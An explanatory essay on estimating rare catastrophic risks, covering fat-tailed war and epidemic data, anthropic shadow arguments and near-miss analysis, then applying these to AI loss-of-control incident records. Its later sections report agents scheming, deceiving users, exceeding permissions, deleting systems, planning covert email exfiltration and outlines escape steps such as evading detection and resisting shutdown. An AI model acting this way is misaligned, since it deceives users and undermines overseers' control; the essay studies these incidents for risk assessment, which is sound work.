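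The true mean of these losses is α/(α − 1), which is 6. The share of the mean that comes from losses larger than t is t^(1 − α), or t^(−0.2). Suppose someone has recorded 100 losses. On average, one loss in 100 is larger than about 46, so the largest recorded loss will typically be around that size. Yet losses larger than 46 account for about 46% of the true mean. If the record contains none of them, its average will be about 3.2, little more than half the true mean.

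| Losses recorded | Typical largest loss | Share of the true mean from still larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 2,150 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

A longer record helps, but very slowly. Halving the share in the last column takes 64 times as many losses.

A few records include a loss so large that it pushes their average far above the true mean of 6, and across all possible records these overestimates balance the underestimates. But about five in six long records have an average below the true mean, and there is only one record of each kind of disaster.

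If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of the record keeps jumping upwards as larger and larger losses arrive instead of settling. Estimates of α for both wars and epidemics fall in this range.

### Two thousand years of war

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) compiles 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. It also includes mass killings by the bloodiest dictatorships. The Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms killed the largest share of people alive at the time, about 19%.

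Cirillo and Taleb analysed the list with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models only the largest observations. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes, which have to hold back the highest seas. For conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, the tail exponent was about 0.67. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll up to the world population of 2015, the exponent was about 0.63.

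An exponent that low implies an infinite mean, which cannot be right, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set a ceiling, H, of 7.2 billion deaths and stretched the scale so that the ceiling moved off to infinity. With L as the smallest death toll in the analysis, a toll of y becomes:

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

For any war far below the ceiling, z is almost the same as y: if a war killed 72 million people, z is about 72.4 million. The difference becomes large only near the ceiling, which no war has approached. They fitted a power-law tail to the stretched figures, converted the result back to real deaths, and calculated the mean, which was now finite. They call it the "shadow mean" because it includes wars that the fitted curve allows but that have not yet happened.

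Among conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the average recorded death toll is 17.7 million. The shadow mean is 36.9 million, 2.1 times as high. With other cut-offs between 50,000 and a million deaths, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.9. On this analysis, averaging two thousand years of large wars underestimates their deadliness by about half.

The same list shows how slowly evidence about large wars accumulates. In absolute numbers, conflicts with at least five million deaths began about 93 years apart on average, and large wars since 1500 seem to have occurred at random, with no trend. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have argued that war is in long-term decline, based partly on the decades since the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb reply that sixty years without such a conflict is far too short to show a change. If these wars arrive at random every 93 years on average,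 the chance of a gap of at least sixty years is about 52%. They conclude that the data cannot yet support or refute a decline.

### The dispute over epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. By middle estimates, the Black Death caused about 39% of these deaths, and together with the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza it caused nearly three-quarters. Without the Black Death, the average would fall to about 3 million.

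The fitted tail exponent for epidemics was about 0.62. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. Correcting the figure for these larger epidemics alone raised the average for all epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million deaths.

Only 25 epidemics lie above the 200,000 threshold, so the estimate of the exponent is rough. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge in a footnote that more data could move the estimate back into the range where the mean is finite. COVID-19 is not among the 25. The paper dates from April 2020, so its table lists only 133,500 deaths from the pandemic, which went on to kill millions.

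Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the data and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits equally well. Such a distribution can have a very heavy tail, but its mean is always finite. Corral generated 72 artificial epidemics from a log-normal and plotted them using the same types of graph that Cirillo and Taleb had used to diagnose an infinite mean. The graphs looked almost the same as those for the real epidemics.

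Corral also tested whether the log-normal fits better than a power law by more than chance would explain. It does when smaller epidemics are included, but not when the test is limited to the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. The power-law exponent also rises steadily as the cut-off for small epidemics goes up, whereas under a true power law it would stay the same. He concludes that a power law is possible but that these data cannot establish it.

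This undermines the claim that the mean is infinite, but not the warning about averages. With Corral's values, his log-normal has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the record. More than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Even with the curve cut off at the world's population, the mean is about 11 million, still higher than Cirillo and Taleb's corrected figure. Under both curves, a large part of the expected harm comes from epidemics worse than any so far.

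### How far to trust the fits

Old death tolls are often little more than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. Scaled to the population of 2015, that is 240 million to more than a billion. Historians long derived the toll from tax censuses taken before and after the fighting, but some of the missing people may have been alive and uncounted, because the rebellion had also reduced the number of tax collectors. The epidemic table also relies on weak sources, including Wikipedia's list of epidemics and an infographic website.

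Cirillo and Taleb tested whether such errors would change their results. For wars, they randomly deleted up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold, repeating this 100,000 times, and the tail stayed heavy enough for an infinite mean in more than 99% of trials. For epidemics, they varied every death toll by up to 20% in either direction and got much the same tail exponent.

These tests handle random mistakes well, but chroniclers may have made the same mistake repeatedly, for example by exaggerating the largest massacres most. Historians also decide what counts as one war. Treating the many campaigns of the "Mongol invasions" as one war produces a single enormous event lasting more than a century. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) splits any conflict longer than 25 years into shorter ones. The earlier paper on wars acknowledges that choosing 25 years rather than 17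 is arbitrary.

Cirillo and Taleb found that any ceiling between 6 and 9 billion deaths led to similar conclusions. But their formula assigns a real probability to wars that kill nearly everyone, and arguably armies would collapse or governments surrender long before then. Halving the ceiling would lower the shadow mean by a little under a quarter. More than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any war on record, so the size of the correction depends mostly on the shape of the curve where there are no data. The multiplier of 2.1 is therefore much less reliable than the direction of the error.

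Researchers also cannot simply apply these exponents to AI. Epidemics have heavy tails because infections spread from person to person, and wars have them because they draw in allies. Some AI harms could grow in a similar way. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread by contagion, and a malicious agent might copy itself from one computer to the next. A deepfake scam, by contrast, takes money from one victim at a time, although one gang can run thousands of scams. Each kind of harm would have its own tail, and the catastrophic kinds have no past events from which to estimate it.

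Fitting a curve to recorded AI incidents and extrapolating to larger ones would not solve this. Cirillo and Taleb discard wars with fewer than 25,000 deaths before fitting the tail, because they consider small events a poor guide to large ones. The same cut-off would remove every AI incident on record. Without a cut-off, anyone using this method would have to assume that voice-cloning fraud and engineered pandemics differ only in size.

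This work's warning about averages does carry over to AI. If a kind of AI harm can multiply, the average damage from past incidents probably understates the damage to expect from future ones, even when the record is complete and accurate.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Any species able to study its past has survived so far, whether it lived on a safe planet or was very lucky on a dangerous one, so its historical record cannot include its own extinction. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

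The effect is negligible for most of the AI catastrophes that people argue about. For example, an attack that killed a million people would leave billions to report it. The effect could matter for human extinction and for disasters that have a good chance of causing it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses volcanoes to illustrate why historical records understate the worst events. Suppose that in any million years there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that humans have only a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50. So 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past, even though the chance of one was 50%.

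Survivors who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier eruptions, and infinite for an event that always kills everyone. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They think the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very large solar flares, to the extent that scientists rely on traces left on Earth. Astronomers can reduce the bias for asteroid impacts by using telescopes to count asteroids that have not hit anything.

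Some people feared that a powerful particle collider might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a new state that would destroy everything it reached. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without triggering it. Ćirković and colleagues object that this record should not reassure anyone, because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

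### What our survival is evidence of

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, argues that ordinary estimates from historical frequencies are probably sound, though he allows that he might have missed something. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, works out the case in detail. He accepts that survivors find eruptions in 9% of past periods, but disputes their conclusion that the true chance is 5.5 times higher. He argues that this conclusion leaves out their own survival as evidence.

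A small calculation shows the effect of the omission. Suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods and geologists find one eruption, an observed frequency of one in 11. One hypothesis is that the true chance of an eruption is 50% per period, and another is that it is one in 11. Both assume that people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 50% | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which hypothesis it favours |
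|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 9.9% | The higher, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower, by 72 to 1 |

Our survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, because eleven periods of frequent and usually fatal eruptions would almost certainly have killed us. If we take our survival for granted, finding even one eruption is a sign that they are common, but this evidence is much weaker. Considering only this evidence, which is in the second row, would lead to the conclusion of Ćirković and colleagues. Multiplying the two rows gives exactly the same ratio as an ordinary coin that came up heads once in 11 tosses. Once we know that there was one eruption, our surviving it adds nothing, because we had a 10% chance of surviving under either hypothesis.

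We could not have observed anything except our own survival, so our survival may not be evidence that the risk of catastrophe was low. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence for it. He ends up with ten living centenarians either way, but the strength of the evidence depends on how he selected them. We therefore need to know which case our own survival resembles.

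Thomas argues for the second by imagining a Martian who lives safe from the Earth's volcanoes and studies its history. She could have found that humans had died out, so when she learns that they survived 11 periods with one eruption, she can clearly count both their survival and the number of eruptions as evidence. A human geologist knows everything she knows about the Earth. He differs only in being human, and it is hard to see how that could affect how often volcanoes erupt.

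Thomas assumes that in normal situations, where people know who they are, they should match their beliefs to the known chances. He acknowledges that this is controversial. Some philosophers start instead from the position of someone who knows that they exist but not which person they are. For someone in that position, learning their identity is evidence for a world with fewer people, because they were less likely to be that particular person in a more crowded one. A fatal eruption reduces the number of people who ever live, so on this view learning their identity should also change how likely they think eruptions are. Thomas replies that we would then be unable to call a coin fair without knowing how many people the toss might bring into existence.

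Someone could also defend the claim of bias by reasoning as if they were bound to be a person living at this stage of a civilisation's history, and comparing themselves only with other such people. Survival up to this stage would then be certain in advance and could not count as evidence. But this seems to assume the conclusion, and it would mean that we could not learn from our survival even if a Martian with the same facts could.

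The 5.5-fold correction therefore looks like a mistake to anyone who accepts none of these unusual starting points. Still, if astronomers used telescope surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit planets like ours, they should expect Earth's craters to show somewhat fewer of the deadliest impacts than that rate implies. But they should not use the craters to revise the rate upwards.

In at least one case, the choice of method makes little practical difference. Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to estimate the frequency of vacuum decay without relying on our survival, using the fact that the Earth formed fairly late in the history of the universe. They concluded with 95% confidence that it happens at most once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that simply using the age of the universe gives a limit of once every 4.5 billion years.

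### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humanity's survival is the strongest example of a record without a catastrophe that still helps estimate risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the survival of *Homo sapiens* to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. More than 99% of all species that ever lived have died out, so it is reasonable to ask how likely ours is to do the same.

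Their basic model assumes a constant yearly risk over the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed.

| Yearly risk of natural extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 67,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.8% |

A risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would have made our survival so unlikely that we can practically exclude it. With less certainty, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000, and accepting a 10% chance of error lowers the limit to about 1 in 87,000. The true risk could be far below any of these figures, because our survival would be almost equally unsurprising at either of the risks in the last two rows.

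Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much observer selection might weaken their result. A species may need to evolve for a long time before it can study its own history, in which case any species that does so must have survived that period. Their adjusted calculation therefore excludes that period and counts only the survival that came after it. If the period lasted 100,000 years, half of the record remains and every upper limit doubles. If it lasted 180,000 years, only a tenth remains and the limit of 1 in 14,000 becomes 1 in 1,400. If humans have only just become able to study their past, no evidence remains.

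Thomas makes the same objection here as he does about volcanoes. We have discovered that humans needed a long time before they could study their past, and they were unlikely to survive that long if the risk was high. When he includes this discovery in the calculation, it cancels the adjustment and restores the original limits. A reader who accepts his argument can therefore use the whole 200,000 years. Even without it, the record still gives a useful limit unless humans needed nearly all of that time before they could study their past.

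This record is so informative because it is long and the hazards stayed much the same. Asteroids and volcanoes threatened people 150,000 years ago roughly as they do today, so each year without extinction is relevant evidence about the risk we still face. Nobody could have overlooked an extinction, so underreporting is not a problem.

None of this applies to new technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons and climate change from their estimate because our ancestors faced only natural risks. Nobody could have started a nuclear war in the first 199,900 years or so, so only the 81 years since 1945 count as exposure to that risk. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7% on its annual probability, thousands of times higher than the limit for natural risks. For extinction through advanced AI, the relevant exposure is a few years at most, and arguably none. Ćirković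 and colleagues also note that deep history generally contains little information about dangers that humans create.

A limit of 1 in 87,000 a year on the risk of extinction from natural causes amounts to about 0.1% per century. Anyone who thinks humanity's total risk of extinction in the next century is well above that has to attribute most of it to human activity, including AI. But the limit gives no reason to think the total is high.

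## Near misses as evidence about disasters

People who trust incident counts reasonably argue that although a disaster may have no precedent, the events that lead up to it can happen many times first, and anyone can count them.

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at about 9% of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes, so the fuel was not damaged. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted. Someone reviewing only past disasters would have had no warning of this accident, although most of the sequence was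 already recorded as a near miss.

### Turning near misses into a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to learn from near misses. American law requires nuclear plants to report many kinds of failure. For each serious one, the programme's analysts estimate how likely it was that the remaining safeguards would also fail and the reactor core would be damaged. If that conditional probability is at least one in a million, they call the event a precursor.

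Suppose 20 plants run for five years, which makes 100 reactor-years, and report three precursors. The numbers here are invented.

| Event | Remaining safeguard | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | Two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 20 | 0.25% |
| The plant loses outside power while one generator is under repair | One generator | 5% |
| A relief valve sticks open | An operator, who overlooks it 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1% |

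The three chances add up to 0.0535 expected accidents in 100 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900 per reactor-year. Without the precursors, an analyst would know only that there had been no accidents, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3% per reactor-year.

How close each event came to disaster matters much more than the number of events. The second event contributes 93% of the total, as much as twenty more events of the first kind would add.

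To use this method, analysts need a map of the paths to core damage, so that they know which safeguards were left, and a failure rate for each safeguard. They can often measure these rates because plants test their generators regularly. Even then, the 0.25% in the first row assumes that the two generators fail independently. If a flood or a shared fault disabled both in 2% of power cuts, the first event would count for at least eight times as much. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at once.

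The programme's first estimate appeared in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), which identified 169 precursors that occurred between 1969 and 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The government's main reactor safety study of the 1970s had calculated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, a rate at least 30 times lower. The nuclear industry's safety institute objected that the new estimate was far too high.

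American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980. At the 1982 rates they would have had between 8 and 20 severe accidents, but they have had none. Even at the lower rate, the chance of having none is about one in 2,000. However, the estimate described the plants of the 1970s, which did have one such accident in a few hundred reactor-years. After Three Mile Island, operators received better training and instruments, and regulators paid more attention to near misses. The estimate was probably too high, and the plants also became safer, but the later record can't show how much of the difference each explains. Warnings based on near misses tend to look too pessimistic afterwards if people act on them.

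### The accident triangle

Many workplaces use near misses more crudely, by counting them. The practice goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce major injuries in proportion. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his records have not survived.

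Fewer small accidents suggest fewer large ones only if both have the same causes. If a warehouse's forklifts keep clipping the shelves, slowing them down will probably prevent deaths as well as minor damage. But many workplace injuries come from slips and cuts, while deaths more often involve heights, vehicles, electricity or explosions. Non-slip flooring can halve a factory's injury rate without reducing the risk of a boiler explosion.

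The rates of reported accidents and fatal accidents can move in opposite directions. *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991, fatal accidents tended to be more frequent when reported accidents were less frequent, with a correlation of −0.82. Underreporting may explain part of this, since a firm that discourages workers from reporting injuries may also neglect serious dangers, and deaths are harder to hide.

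BP made the same mistake at its Texas City refinery. In March 2005, workers there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect everyday hazards such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows.

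### The Space Shuttle

Before NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely, but NASA had also documented near misses. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 8.

Estimates inside NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report of the Rogers Commission, the official inquiry on which he served. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 successful flights could not show which group was right, because a run of 24 successes had a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' 1 in 100 and a nearly 100% chance at the managers' 1 in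 100,000.

The records of other rockets gave more reason for doubt. Feynman cites a safety official's review of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be a fairer estimate for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100.

The near misses occurred in the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Workers assembled each booster from segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On seven of the 24 flights, gas damaged or leaked past these seals. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttle came back each time, and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. In one case, gas eroded a ring a third of the way through. NASA described this as a safety factor of three, because tests suggested that the ring would hold until the erosion was three times as deep. Feynman compared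 this to claiming a safety margin for a bridge after an ordinary load had cracked a beam a third of the way through. An engineer would conclude from the crack that the design had failed.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold. They and NASA compared the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals. The comparison seemed inconclusive because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The Rogers Commission later found that the link between cold and damage was much clearer once the undamaged flights were included.

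| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. *Challenger* launched at 36°F (2°C), colder than any earlier flight. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and all seven people on board died.

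The near misses were therefore informative only when compared with the flights on which nothing had gone wrong. The flights with damage could not show on their own how much the cold raised the risk, just as a list of AI incidents cannot show how often a model misbehaves.

NASA made a similar mistake with insulating foam, which broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. Investigators later found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which they had usable pictures. Because shuttles that lost foam kept landing safely, managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam broke a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. The whole programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

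### Why people treat near misses as successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments to test whether other people would make NASA's mistake, and reported the results in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes this line of research.

In one experiment, business students, NASA employees and space-industry contractors judged a fictional manager, Chris, who had launched an unmanned spacecraft under time pressure without investigating a possible design flaw or holding a peer review. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but that the craft could still send data because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Participants rated Chris about as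 highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, even though the escape had revealed the flaw.

In another experiment, participants, again including students and NASA staff, decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. A severe sandstorm was 95% likely, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms without damage. Three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

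The first group's choice is not obviously irrational. If the true risk were 40%, the rover would survive three storms in a row only about 22% of the time, so a good record is some reason to think the risk is lower. But participants in both groups said they believed the 40% figure. The earlier escapes had made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more precautions when they saw an event as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when they saw only that no disaster had happened. Two people can therefore read the same list of AI incidents and form opposite impressions, because one notices how often systems break their limits and the other notices how little harm they do.

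### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory is the closest thing AI has to a public file of near misses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, including more than 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June.

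Most of the incidents did little harm. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for an Australian gym class to get its own user a place. In other cases, agents imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype was used to find "scheming", which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's users or developers. The researchers also counted related behaviour that might lead to scheming, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside words for deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model discarded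 all but 183,420 posts, and a second scored those that remained from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 means that scheming or related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. After the researchers merged duplicates and removed experiments, 698 incidents had a score of 5 or more.

The total depends heavily on that cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent tried to contribute code to matplotlib, a widely used software package, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. To check the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of two human reviewers on 52 posts. The model agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the reviewers agreed with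 each other, but 52 posts is a small sample for a system that screens millions.

The total also depends on who posts on X. Most of this year's reports came from software developers. A hospital administrator is less likely to recognise odd behaviour in an AI system, and a bank's programmer may not be allowed to share a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that the true number of cases is almost certainly higher, but that nobody outside the AI companies can tell by how much.

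Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so increased discussion of scheming does not explain the whole increase. But several new agents came out during the study, so heavier use or a greater readiness to report incidents could explain much of the rise, as with other incident counts. Posts on X cannot show how often an agent could have schemed but did not.

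The later figures are harder to interpret than the headlines suggest. The "more than 300" reports in July roughly match the 319 in the month to 12 March. If July's count was almost double June's, June's was only about half the March level. Unless the observatory changed its method, reports must have fallen in the spring and risen again in the summer. The attack on Hugging Face became news in mid-July, which may have made users quicker to post about their own agents.

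News coverage of such a tally can also create new entries elsewhere. The OECD's monitor has a separate entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for coverage of the July figures, and it classifies that coverage as describing harms that have already occurred.

### From incidents to a probability of catastrophe

The nuclear programme's method would require an estimate, for each incident, of the chance that it could have ended in catastrophe. There is no agreed figure. If each of the 1,600 incidents had carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance, the overall chance of catastrophe would have been about 15%. At one in a billion each, it would have been about one in 600,000. The number of incidents is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what is assumed about how an incident such as an agent deleting emails might lead to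 a disaster.

People do not agree on what the disaster would be. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reviewed 130 works on loss of control and found that some definitions cover failures that are already happening, while others apply only to superintelligent systems. Its researchers instead extracted 12 concrete scenarios. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) arranges scenarios by how many people they would affect, how badly, and how hard they would be to stop. This helps readers compare possible outcomes, but it does not estimate how likely a present-day incident is to lead to one of them.

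Other schemes rank incidents without attaching probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, starting at level 0, where nobody has observed any sign of trouble. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of that summer's incidents at level 2, which covers isolated incidents in real use. But nobody has observed enough cases to know how often level 2 leads to anything worse.

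Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of three outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes her saying that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far the agents seemed to have got towards a takeover, not the probability of one. The remaining steps might be much harder than those already taken, or easy for the next model.

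METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* comes closer to the nuclear approach because it accounts for which safeguards remained. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR graded each case by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Five involved active deception that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

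That is reassuring about these agents, if companies do the monitoring. METR also judged that keeping a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. But it chose many of the cases because they were interesting, and it cannot rule out much worse ones that companies missed or did not disclose. The list therefore cannot show how often such cases occur, and a grade for the safeguard needed does not measure how likely that safeguard is to fail.

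Even a well-documented near miss can be hard to convert into a probability. OpenAI disclosed one on 18 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. To estimate the chance of harm, an analyst would need to know why the agent didn't run the scripts. If a reliable control prevented it, the chance was small. If the agent just happened to do something else next, it might run them in perhaps one out of three repeats of the same situation.

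The accident triangle's question about causes also applies to the observatory's data. Some of the incidents did real damage. In one, Amazon's cloud-computing business had a 13-hour outage after a coding agent deleted and rebuilt part of a system. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the more harmful incidents were hard to attribute to deliberate scheming, and that misunderstood instructions or poor judgement might explain several of them better. If so, developers could prevent most of the damage by making agents more competent, without reducing their tendency to deceive. Harmful incidents would become rarer, while the danger from deception that worries safety researchers could stay the same or grow.

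### Which disasters give warning

Near misses are useful evidence about a disaster when people know how it would happen and can observe the smaller steps that lead to it. Reactor accidents often meet this condition, because engineers know how a core overheats and operators must by law report the failures that can lead to it.

Near misses could provide some evidence about the risk of some kinds of AI catastrophe. An agent that escaped its developer's control would probably have to leave its test environment, avoid detection, find computers to run on and resist being shut down. Companies already see agents take the first of these steps, and they could measure how often their alarms and shutdown systems fail, much as nuclear plants test their backup generators. The later steps are more speculative, so any estimate of the risk would depend on judgements about what future models could do.

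Near misses are also useful as evidence only if people can still detect them as models improve. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the incidents they study to near misses in aviation, and suggest that more sophisticated concealment could warn of a time when users can no longer easily detect scheming. Their method would then find only the clumsier cases. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control already lags behind what AI systems can do. A decline in reported incidents could then mean that agents had become either more obedient or better at hiding their misbehavior.

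An engineered pandemic might give even less warning. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with a pathogen and then failed in the laboratory would have good reason to keep quiet. The developer might notice some of the conversations but would rarely learn how close the person had come to succeeding. The public might not learn of any attempt until one succeeded, even if many had failed before.

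## The argument for estimating risks without a track record, and the objections

When a kind of disaster has never happened and may give little warning, people can either decide without a probability or estimate one from other evidence. AI safety researchers generally favour estimating. Their critics reply that the estimates are guesses and draw attention away from harms that are already documented.

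### The argument in five steps

The case for estimating goes roughly like this:

1. Some possible harms are so large that people cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error.
2. Such a harm has no record before the first time it happens.
3. Governments and companies must still decide what to do about it, and doing nothing is also a decision.
4. Treating the missing probability as zero is itself an estimate.
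5. It is therefore better to estimate the risk openly, so that other people can check the reasoning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot deal with threats to humanity's survival by waiting for the damage and learning from it. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that humanity can never learn from such a failure because it has to avoid every one. Ord also defended stating the risks as numbers, because phrases such as "a small chance" mean very different things to different readers.

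In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a psychological reason to expect people to neglect dangers that have not yet happened. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so those who have never seen a severe flood often decline to insure against one.

Some critics accept the start of this argument. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known objection to estimates of AI extinction risk, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), and in it they acknowledge that concrete evidence may come too late.

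The argument's first step is strictly true only of extinction. If an AI-assisted attack killed a million people, the survivors could learn from it, as reactor operators learned from Three Mile Island. For a catastrophe of that size, proponents have to argue instead that waiting to learn from the first one would do too much harm.

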